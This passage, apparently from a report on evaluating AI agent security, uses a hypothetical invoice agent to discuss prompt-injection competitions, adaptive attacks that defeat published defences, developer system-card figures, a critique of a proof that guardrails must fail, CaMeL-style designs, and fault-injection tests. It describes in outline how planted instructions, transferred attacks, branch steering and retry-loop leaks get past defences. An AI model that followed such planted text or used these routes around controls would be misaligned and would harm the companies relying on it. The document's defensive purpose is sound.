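In the 2025 competition, every model broke the rules in every type of scenario. The 1.8 million attempts average roughly 1,900 for each pairing of model and scenario, which is a very large number of tries. Zou and colleagues give a higher average success rate of 12.7%, apparently because they divide by user sessions instead of individual attempts. Attacks through outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% when the participant talked to the agent directly. That difference matters for the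 invoice agent because outsiders write most of what it reads. The competition also rewarded participants for getting agents to produce forbidden content, so its overall success rate doesn't measure hijacking alone.

The later competition had a stricter definition of success. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the attacker's goal and give the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. This requirement is sensible because many users read only the final answer. If an agent pays a fraudulent invoice but mentions the odd payment in its summary, the user has a chance to call the bank.

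Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, after an average of about 320 attempts per scenario, and they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For most models, successful attacks accumulated at a fairly steady rate, so there was little sign that the attackers were running out of ideas when the competition ended.

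Some conditions favoured the attackers. They could see the conversation before their planted text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues had also asked developers to turn off any separate filters, so the results describe models without that protection. They call the rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks of this kind. But the rates are averages over hundreds of thousands of attempts by people of very different ability, so someone who already knew the best attacks would probably have exceeded that bound.

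### How attacks transfer between models

Both competitions produced attacks that also worked on models they weren't written for. Zou and colleagues collected 4,700 successful attacks into a benchmark and ran them on 19 models, including two that hadn't taken part. The models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt, and most did so in nearly all scenarios with ten. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, so if the company bought a second agent to approve the invoice agent's payments, it would have a reason to choose one that runs on a different developer's model.

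Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks and found that they transferred mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Only 44 of the attacks had broken Opus 4.5, and participants could adapt successful attacks from one model to another, which may have made transfer look easier than it is. The pattern still makes sense if attacks that get past strong training exploit something the models share. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

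One successful replay also doesn't show that an attack works reliably. Each attack ran only once per model in the competition, and many failed when the researchers tried them again on the same model. A second run would help separate reliable attacks from those that succeeded by chance.

Because attacks can transfer between models, a company gets less protection from limiting attempts on its own agent. If staff block a supplier after three suspicious invoices, he may have only three tries against the real system. But he could practise thousands of times on another model, or on his own copy of the same one, and send only the attacks that worked there. Testers who allow only three attempts in total would underestimate him. A better test would allow many practice attempts but only a few against the real agent, and report both limits.

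### Defences that had looked strong

Nasr and colleagues applied adaptive attacks to 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some defences protected against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model produce something its developer forbids. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

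The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. In some cases they used a language model to generate and improve attacks. In others they trained the attacking model on its own successes or used mathematical information from inside the target. More than 500 people also competed to break five of the defences.

One type of defence gives the model extra instructions or repeats the user's request. Debenedetti and colleagues had already doubted that this would withstand an informed attacker. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two such defences, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Training a model on known attacks worked no better. One model trained this way had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

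Separate filters were generally weak too, although attackers succeeded only 71% of the time against one of them. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request and checks whether it tries to take the same actions. Even an attacker who didn't know about this check succeeded 76% of the time against an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B, and knowing the design raised that to 95%.

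The results for individual agents show how little a fixed score can reveal. The attack software had up to 800 queries per case:

| Agent and defence | Utility without attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard filter | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
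| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, marked-up text | 76% | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini withstood the fixed attack every time but fell to the adaptive one in three cases out of four. The PIGuard filter made Gemini 2.5 Pro harder to hijack but cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed almost in half. An assessor who reported only the fall in attack success from 30% to 0% would be using very misleading evidence to recommend a defence that severely limits the agent's ordinary work. The median includes only cases in which the attack eventually worked, so it makes the stronger combinations look somewhat easier to break than they were.

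These results don't show that every defence fails. The researchers left out designs in which the agent plans its actions before it reads outside material, because most of the attacks they had selected couldn't succeed against such an agent. They also left out AgentDojo's simulated bank, which they considered less realistic. The exact rates therefore shouldn't be applied to the invoice agent, though expecting its filter to do much better would be optimistic.

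### What developers reported in 2026

Developers usually publish security results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 appeared in July, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared in September. Both companies report large improvements in resisting prompt injection, but their tests aren't directly comparable.

| Model and setting | Who ran the test | Safeguards | Attempts | Attack success |
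|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's attack software | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | The same | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same | The same | On | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, 28 mixed scenarios | Described as external red teaming | On by default | 1 | 0.2% |
| The same | The same | On by default | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, web browsing | Apparently Anthropic | On by default | Unclear | 0% |
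| GPT-6 Astra, indirect injection | OpenAI | Not specified | 1 query | 0.21% |

The Opus 4.6 figures deserve some caution because they come from Superalign, a secondary source. Both results for 200 attempts are multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests there may have been as few as 14 scenarios. If so, the safeguards made the difference in only three. The same source gives a rate of 0% after 200 attempts for a restricted coding agent, with or without safeguards, so one model can seem very secure in one job and insecure in another.

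TechFeed reports that the Opus 5 test has 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and operating a computer, and uses 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. Anthropic developed the test with Gray Swan, UK AISI and CAISI. The previous model, Opus 4.8, had attack success rates of 0.5% after one attempt and 5.5% after 15. Opus 5's improvement on those rates is real progress against a hard set of attacks. But the 15 attempts seem to come from a stored collection, so the test probably shows how Opus 5 handles many fixed attacks rather than an attacker who studies the model.

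Anthropic runs a separate group of tests with adaptive attackers, covering coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in the browser test's 129 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were independent and typical of real browsing, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with that result, so the word "solved" in the headline goes further than the evidence. It is also unclear how much of the result is due to the model itself. Anthropic says its tests include safeguards unless it states otherwise, but it contrasts this with a version of the model that has none, so "safeguards" may refer to training, separate filters or both.

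OpenAI reports that the share of queries on which the model resisted attack rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share of successful attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. At that rate, an attacker making 100 independent queries would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. The test uses GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the model may have learned to resist this kind of attacker particularly well. OpenAI also ran tests with Gray Swan, which are a useful check on its own tests.

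OpenAI's jailbreak tests deal with this problem more directly. They include attackers that OpenAI kept out of training, some of which adapt over several turns. OpenAI counts the model as successful at n attempts only if it resists all n. It ran these tests without the additional safeguards that customers get. If developers reported hijacking results in the same way, customers could compare models at the number of attempts that suited their own risk.

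Developers are dropping older tests because recent models do too well on them. OpenAI has retired two prompt-injection tests, and Anthropic has replaced the benchmark from the 2025 competition. The organisers share attack data with developers to help them strengthen their models, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement will carry over to new attacks. Gray Swan has tried to keep up by repeating its indirect prompt injection competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, which makes the Beam model, is also helping to sponsor a public contest to attack agents in the software that customers use. This should test whole systems better than tests with the filters turned off.

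### How much weight the results can bear

The obvious objection to adaptive tests is that their results depend on the attackers as much as on the agent. In the indirect prompt injection competition, four people produced all the attacks in four of the five most widely effective families. Without them, several models might have looked more secure. Nasr and colleagues also found large differences between attackers. Their human participants together succeeded in all 29 cases, while the attack software succeeded in 69%. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the software.

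Incentives can also distort results. In one part of that human competition, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 9.3% without a defence and 23.8% with a filter in front of it. The filter is very unlikely to have made the agent easier to hijack. Different people may have made the two groups of attempts. The organisers also paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to submit shorter versions, which could raise the success rate without revealing a new weakness.

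Competition results are still useful, although these are good reasons to distrust small differences in them. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and changed their order for each participant, so people couldn't easily avoid a model with a strong reputation. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and their ranking stayed fairly stable, so it is probably more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

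Standard attack budgets would make agents easier to compare. Testers could test every agent with the same attacking software, the same information and the same number of attempts, then report attack success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The results would still depend on the attacker, but every agent would face the same one. The standard would need regular updates because attacking models improve. When testers introduce a new attacker, they should also run it against an older agent so that old and new results stay comparable.

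The objection that failing to break an agent proves little is harder to answer. Nasr and colleagues accept it, arguing that a failed attack does not prove a defence is secure. Their attack software usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, yet people succeeded in cases where it had failed. A tester who saw only the software's results might have concluded that the remaining cases were secure, and more attempts with the same method would have strengthened that mistaken conclusion.

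A failed attack is still informative if the report describes the attacker. Suppose experienced testers spend two weeks and 5,000 attempts on the invoice agent and never obtain a payment. Someone else might still succeed, but the company has learned that an amateur couldn't do it in an afternoon. Nasr and colleagues give less credit for making attacks harder, since they don't consider a defence truly secure if a day's use of ordinary hardware can beat it. That standard is reasonable for a researcher who claims to have solved the problem. But extra effort and delay have practical value for a company with a payment cap and staff who watch for odd invoices, provided that the attacker can't do all his practising elsewhere.

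It also matters who runs the test, because a developer that tests its own defence has an interest in stopping early, even if nobody does so deliberately. VentureBeat describes an outside test of GPT-5.2 by the company Promptfoo, in which jailbreak success rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in conversations of several turns. OpenAI's system card for that model had no equivalent figures. Outside testers have interests as well. Gray Swan develops security tests commercially, and developers sponsored its competitions and helped write the report on the later one. The involvement of UK AISI and the US centre is reassuring, particularly since both received the full data from the later competition. Their experts could also settle disputes about the automatic judging in the 2025 competition.

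A company that can't organise a competition can still hire testers who didn't build its agent, as MEASURE 1.3 encourages. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers about every defence in the system. The company should also let the testers attack the version it intends to use, with its real permissions and a simulated bank, and pay them more if they succeed.

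## What proofs and secure designs can guarantee

Red teams can try only some attacks, but a mathematical proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including those nobody has thought of. A NIST scientist has used such a proof to argue that no set of guardrails can stop every malicious prompt. Other researchers have designed agents that are guaranteed to withstand certain attacks. Both claims can be right, because stopping malicious prompts is a different task from limiting what those prompts can make an agent do.

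### The argument that guardrails must fail

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) applies Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. Gödel showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. The article appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, and Vassilev's preprint (2025) contains the proofs.

Vassilev concludes in NIST's June 2026 press release, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust" against adversarial prompts. A universally robust set would withstand every possible prompt, so failing on even one in a trillion would disqualify it. Vassilev defines guardrails broadly as policies, technical controls and monitoring, from prompt filters to approval steps before an action. He models them as a "checker", which accepts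 a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. The organisation's policy determines which prompts are unacceptable.

The main theorem assumes that prompts can be of any length and that computing power is unlimited. The proof follows a 1974 version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding a harmless sentence.
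2. Choose a number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". Fewer than 2^(n+1) programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Now write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of that statement. The program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number of bits for everything else. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits and n is 11,000, the program has about 10,014 bits, which is fewer than n.
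4. If the program ever output a prompt, a program shorter than n bits would have produced it, and the statement would be false. The checker accepts only true statements, so the program never outputs anything. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts, but the checker can't verify it for any of them.

Vassilev infers from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. Another theorem extends the result to real systems, which limit prompt length.

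### Where the proof falls short

The four steps establish a result about proofs, but the conclusion about guardrails doesn't follow from it. The unprovable statement concerns how short a program can produce a prompt, which has nothing to do with whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev's example of a statement to check is that a given prompt is unacceptable under the policy, but the proof uses a different statement. The proof also takes its prompts from those the policy already blocks, so it never produces a harmful prompt that gets through.

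A filter also doesn't need a proof to block a prompt. It can block a prompt because its score is too high, or block everything it can't show to be safe. For example, a filter that accepts only 50 prewritten requests, all known to be harmless, is finite and lets no adversarial prompt through. A chatbot with this filter would not be very useful, so a valid theorem would have to require that the filter also accept ordinary requests, which Vassilev's proof does not do.

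Another problem with the version for real systems is that its proof works only if the search program, which has to contain the checker, is shorter than some of the prompts. At Vassilev's average of four characters per token, a million-token prompt takes up about four megabytes. A guardrail that is a billion-parameter language model would take up about a gigabyte, so the proof doesn't seem to cover it.

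No one appears to have published a criticism of the proof. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports the result without questioning it.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a narrower but more convincing theorem. It requires the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, and it assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of computing time to solve. Roughly, an attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. Under these assumptions, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. The theorem doesn't show this for every model, and it doesn't rule out a filter as slow as the model. But companies generally want filters to be fast and cheap,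 so the limit matters in practice.

### An attack that exists may still be hard to find

Vassilev's conclusion is probably true for any chatbot that accepts free text, but the existence of a successful prompt is weak evidence of risk. Every online account also has a string that opens it, its password. If the password is twelve random lower-case letters, an attacker is very unlikely to guess it, because there are about 95 quadrillion possibilities.

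Nobody has a comparable figure for prompts. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, attack software that got past the PIGuard filter typically needed fewer than 50 queries to do so. This is better evidence against filters than Vassilev's theorem because it measures how much work an attack takes. Vassilev acknowledges that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works.

The theorem doesn't address harm either. A prompt that defeats every filter on the invoice agent might make it write something rude to a supplier or request a payment of $1 million. The bank's $60,000 daily cap would still stop the payment.

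NIST advises organisations to adopt a "continuous-monitor-and-update" model instead of treating security as something they finish before release. Under this model, red teams constantly look for new adversarial prompts, developers update the guardrails against each one the red teams find, and the organisation prepares to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

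Whether a company has reached that point depends partly on other companies. Suppose it costs $100,000 to find a prompt that makes invoice agents pay $19,000 for a $1,900 order. The attacker gains $17,100 per company, so he loses money if he attacks only one but profits once he has defrauded six. If the companies share what they find, fast updates may stop the prompt from working before he reaches the sixth.

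The advice is sensible even though the proof doesn't show that it's needed. Fixed benchmarks can catch old weaknesses that return after an update, while the red team looks for new ones.

### How CaMeL limits an agent's actions

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, presents CaMeL, a design that assumes some malicious instructions will get through. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains how it builds on his earlier proposal to split an agent between two language models: a planner that never reads untrusted text and a second model that reads it but has no tools.

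On the invoice agent, CaMeL would work like this:

1. The finance manager asks the agent to pay every invoice that matches an open order. The planning model sees this request but no invoices, and turns it into a short program in a restricted version of the Python language.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. When it needs a fact from an invoice, it asks the reading model, which returns a value in a fixed format, such as an order number.
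3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. An amount taken from an invoice keeps its "untrusted" tag, as does anything calculated from it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these tags with the company's security policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the attacker another supplier's home address. The instruction may fool the reading model, but the model can't look up the address or send an email, because the program has no step that does either and nothing in the invoice can add one.

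The inflated invoice is harder to stop because the program already includes a payment. If the program takes the amount from the invoice, the reading model can return $19,000 and the program will still run as planned. Willison describes a similar flaw in his original design that let an attacker change the address to which an agent sends a document. CaMeL's tags can prevent this if the policy is strict enough. The company could require the account to come from its list of approved suppliers and the amount from the order database. The program would then take only the order number from the invoice and look up everything else.

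A dishonest supplier could still give the number of another of his open orders, for goods he hasn't delivered. CaMeL would allow this payment unless the company also required a delivery record. The guarantee therefore depends on the quality of the policy, which someone at the company has to write and keep up to date.

### What the protection costs

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in CaMeL's original results, the system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. For a company that moves money, the drop of seven percentage points in task completion would be a modest tradeoff.

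Later tests suggest that the price can be much higher for payments. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's simulated bank and compared it with Randori, an agent they designed themselves. They ran each of the 16 user tasks three times. The results with the model MiMo-v2.5 were:

| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
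| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, exceptions allowed | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no exceptions | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

With GPT-5.2, turning on CaMeL's checks reduced completed tasks from 32 to 18. Many banking tasks require the agent to read something untrusted and then pay, which a strict policy forbids. These results come from the designers of a rival system, some of CaMeL's runs under attack didn't finish, and 16 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. But Garby and colleagues also cite a separate study of AgentDojo's Slack workplace, in which another system completed 15 of 21 tasks with its policies off and eight with them on. CaMeL completed seven under the same conditions.

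The table also suggests that most of the protection comes from fixing the plan in advance. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan would normally never use. Even without policy checks, only about 1% of attacks succeeded. Switching the checks off would still be a mistake, because these were fixed attacks, and an attacker who knew the plan would target the values it takes from outside.

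A fixed plan limits an agent more when the agent has to discover what to do as it works. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through, so AgentDojo makes designs like CaMeL look more useful than they are. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark require such changes, and they report that CaMeL's utility drops severely there. The invoice agent does much the same thing every day, so a fixed plan suits it better than it would suit an office assistant.

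Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried to extend the approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Because the planning model never sees the screen, it has to write a program that covers what might appear there. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, which is a large loss but still a notable result under this restriction.

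### Assumptions behind the guarantee

CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. If an employee pastes text from a stranger's email into her request, the planning model will process it as part of her request. The guarantee also requires the interpreter to tag every source correctly and control every tool call. An old reporting tool that bypassed the interpreter would not have this protection.

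The interpreter can have faults too. Garby and colleagues found ways for secret information to leak through CaMeL without the right tag. One involves the loop that retries a failed program. This loop runs outside the part of the system that tracks data. An attacker who can tell whether the policy blocked an attempt learns one bit of information, and repeated attempts could reveal a whole secret.

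The design does not cover some harms. An attacker can still make the reading model write a false summary, and a person may act on it even though the agent took no forbidden action. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers excluded this kind of attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) adds that a reply drafted by the reading model could carry hidden instructions to the user's colleagues.

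An attacker may also be able to choose among actions the plan already allows. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". In one of their tests, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement led the agent to a malicious website because the plan included a step for closing cookie notices. They left out CaMeL's policies, which are hard to apply to mouse clicks because the same click can close a notice or delete a file.

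Asking a person to approve doubtful actions can fill some of these gaps, but Willison and the CaMeL paper warn that people tire of such requests.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Some researchers have gone further and used software to check every step of their proofs. Garby and colleagues did this for the programming language in which they built Randori. Their theorem covers any program that makes no exceptions, even when an attacker has taken over the planning model, provided the developer has tagged the data sources correctly and put the right checks on the tools.

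In practice, Randori works better when it allows exceptions. Its planning model can specify in advance that the agent may use a particular untrusted value, such as an amount in a file. With such an exception, the proof still guarantees that secrets are protected, but not that the value is trustworthy. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models, both with the same combination of task and attack. The user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's developers saw the same attack succeed and placed it outside their threat model. The invoice agent's company can't exclude this attack as easily, because invoices are themselves payment instructions.

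In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) compares an agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if it leaks nothing that the twin wouldn't leak. This definition allows intended disclosures, such as sharing the user's free times with someone who requests a meeting. Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if, as soon as it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that a planted instruction could use. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call and that the timing of the model's obedience doesn't depend on secrets or on the controls' responses.

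This theorem would help the company with leaked addresses but not with fraudulent payments, because Dongol excludes attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything. The company also couldn't take away the agent's payment tool after the first invoice, because the agent would then never pay anyone. As Dongol points out, a system that blocks every action would also pass, so the assessor still has to measure utility.

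In one of Dongol's examples, a person's approval permits the next message whatever it contains, so a planted instruction can make the agent use that approval to send something else. For payments, a clerk at the company should therefore approve an exact amount to an exact account, and the bank should reject anything different.

### Why the two results are compatible

Vassilev concludes that some malicious prompt will always get past the guardrails. CaMeL's guarantee would still hold even if the attacker's text completely misled the model that reads it. The guarantee is only that the misled model can't add steps to the plan or use data in ways the policy forbids.

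Vassilev's conclusion does not appear to rule out CaMeL, even though his definition of guardrails includes controls on actions. A control such as the bank's cap does not depend on detecting malicious prompts, so no wording can get past it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) makes a similar distinction between defences that try to detect malicious text, which can't offer firm guarantees, and those that stop untrusted data from influencing the agent's decisions.

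A design with firm guarantees can still be attacked through its weaker parts, and such systems have had little adaptive testing. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules, on a small open-weight model. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack written to exploit it succeeded 2.6% of the time. However, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%. The adaptive attack may have been weak, since the disguise meant to fool Progent seems to have made the agent less likely to follow the attacker's instructions. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools of this kind, and they describe the result as preliminary.

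### What an assessor could accept

Vassilev's theorem contains no information about any particular agent, so an assessor shouldn't use it to fail one. It is also weak support for rejecting a supplier's claim that its filter blocks every attack, whereas a successful adaptive attack would disprove that claim. The assessor can treat NIST's monitoring model as a reasonable standard and ask the company for evidence of following it, such as the dates and results of red-team exercises, the number of days between finding an attack and blocking it, and proof that old attacks still fail after each update. These records show how well the company maintains its defences, but they don't establish a maximum for its losses.

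A proof about a design can support a much stronger claim if the company's agent meets the proof's assumptions. The assessor should ask for the exact theorem and its assumptions, then check each assumption on the running system. She would confirm that the planning model never receives text from an invoice, that every tool call goes through the interpreter, and that the payment policy is the one the company approved. A proof about a published version of the software doesn't automatically apply to a copy the company's engineers have changed.

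She can also test the design without searching for a clever prompt. She connects a copy of the system to a simulated bank and replaces the reading model with a simple program that returns whatever an attacker would want, such as a false amount or someone else's order number. If the agent still makes no forbidden payment, the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker is. Any harmful payment that goes through reveals a gap in the policy. The company can then close the gap or have a red team measure how easily an attacker could exploit it with a real invoice.

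## Tests of recovery from faults and disruption

A design like CaMeL can keep an attacker from redirecting a payment, but the company also needs to know what its invoice agent will do when the order database stops responding. Testers can find out by causing the failure themselves. This method is called fault injection, and engineers used it on ordinary computer systems for decades before applying it to AI agents.

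### How testers inject faults

Testers usually put a small piece of software between the agent and whatever it calls. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes such interceptors, which can delay a reply, return an error or swap the real reply for a false one while the agent's own code stays the same. The testers choose when the fault happens, so they can compare the run with one in which nothing went wrong. For the invoice agent, they might try these faults:

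| Fault | Safe response | Dangerous response |
|---|---|---|
| The order database is down | Hold the invoice and report the problem | Pay without checking |
| The bank makes a payment but its confirmation never arrives | Ask the bank whether the payment went through | Pay again |
| The database returns last month's orders | Notice the date and ask a person | Pay for an order the company has cancelled |
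| An update renames the "amount" field | Read the tool's new description, or stop | Guess the amount |
| The server restarts halfway through a batch | Resume after the last completed payment | Start again from the first invoice |
| The agent's stored notes on a supplier are corrupt | Check the notes against the supplier record | Act on the notes |

Retrying is the right response to a brief database timeout, but it can cause a double payment if the first payment went through and only the bank's confirmation was lost. Testers should therefore check the bank account and the company's books after each run, as well as whether the agent continued its task.

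Existing test software covers some of these faults better than others. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can disturb model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, but lists memory faults as future work. A company whose agent has a memory may have to write its own memory tests, and it should be able to replay them exactly. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) makes its tests repeatable by using simulated tools and a fixed plan of faults, which makes it easier to compare an agent before and after an update.

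### Faults that agents miss

An agent can only respond to a fault if it notices it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models in 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks, in settings such as travel booking and share trading. Except for fault-free comparison trials, each trial was set to include one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a wrong value in the right format. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials where the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% of trials where it returned a plausible wrong value.

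The agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable trials where the tool had worked. If they raised false alarms at the same rate when the value was wrong, they actually detected only about 44% of the wrong values.

Kraishan measured recovery by checking whether the agent left the simulated environment in the same state as a fault-free run. The baseline is 63.3%, the rate at which two fault-free runs matched each other. The match rate fell to 39.9% after the loss of a tool but stayed near 60% after the other faults, even when the agent had received a wrong value. That result does not rule out harmful errors, because an agent can pass a wrong number to its user without changing the environment. The invoice agent might put that number straight into a payment.

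The drop was much larger in a harder test, ToolMaze. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, gave nine models 400 tasks, first without faults and then with four kinds of fault. A visible fault produced an error message, while a hidden one produced a believable but wrong result. A temporary fault went away if the agent tried again, and a permanent one didn't. The researchers also tried a longer prompt that warned of tool failures and outlined ways to recover, which they used only in the runs with faults. Two of the models completed these shares of tasks:

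| Model and prompt | No fault | Visible, temporary | Visible, permanent | Hidden, temporary | Hidden, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

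The warning helped a great deal, but the warned agents still failed on most tasks with hidden faults. Kraishan gave two models a shorter, one-line instruction to check each result, which raised detection by less than three percentage points. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a sentence in the prompt will fix the problem.

Checks outside the model are probably safer. For example, the company could reject any order amount that differs from the supplier's quote. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that asking an agent to reflect on its own work doesn't make recovery reliable, and proposes a monitor that bases recovery decisions on what the tools returned.

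### Princeton's study of reliability

The Princeton researchers who commented on NIST's benchmark draft have tried to measure reliability more broadly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. Their twelve metrics cover four dimensions:

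- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and is higher for the tasks it gets right.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are.

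One evaluation ran every task five times and, in separate tests, injected faults with a probability of 20%. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability gains were moderate on customer service tasks and barely visible on general tasks. The overall reliability score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

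Consistency of outcome was low for all the models. The score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score is hard to interpret without the success rate.

Most models did very well on the fault tests, which seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues. The results probably differ because the Princeton team injected mainly errors an agent could see, such as failed logins and timeouts, rather than wrong data that looked believable. Rewording the user's request caused many models more trouble than the faults did. An assessor who reads that an agent handles faults well should ask which faults the testers used.

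### The chance of succeeding every time

A company that relies on an agent every day needs to know how consistently it succeeds at the same task. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed. If each run independently has a 90% chance of success, the probability that eight runs all succeed is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

That calculation works for one task with a known success rate, but it can be badly wrong when applied to an average across tasks. Suppose the invoice agent always handles nine suppliers' invoices correctly and always fails on the tenth's. Its average success rate and its pass^8 are both 90%, because it never fails on the other nine. Testers should therefore run each task several times, calculate pass^k for each one and then average the results.

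*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines repeated runs with reworded requests and injected faults, including timeouts, rate limits, incomplete replies and stale data. Its 1,280 runs covered 20 tasks and two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Gemini completed a task in both of two runs 96.9% of the time under normal conditions, but only 84% with both reworded requests and faults. Testing each kind of stress separately would have missed their combined effect.

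Gupta also found that a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that reflects on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. Chance could explain this difference. The study ran each task at most twice in each condition, so it can't show how quickly success falls over eight or more runs.

### Whether agents need 99.999% reliability

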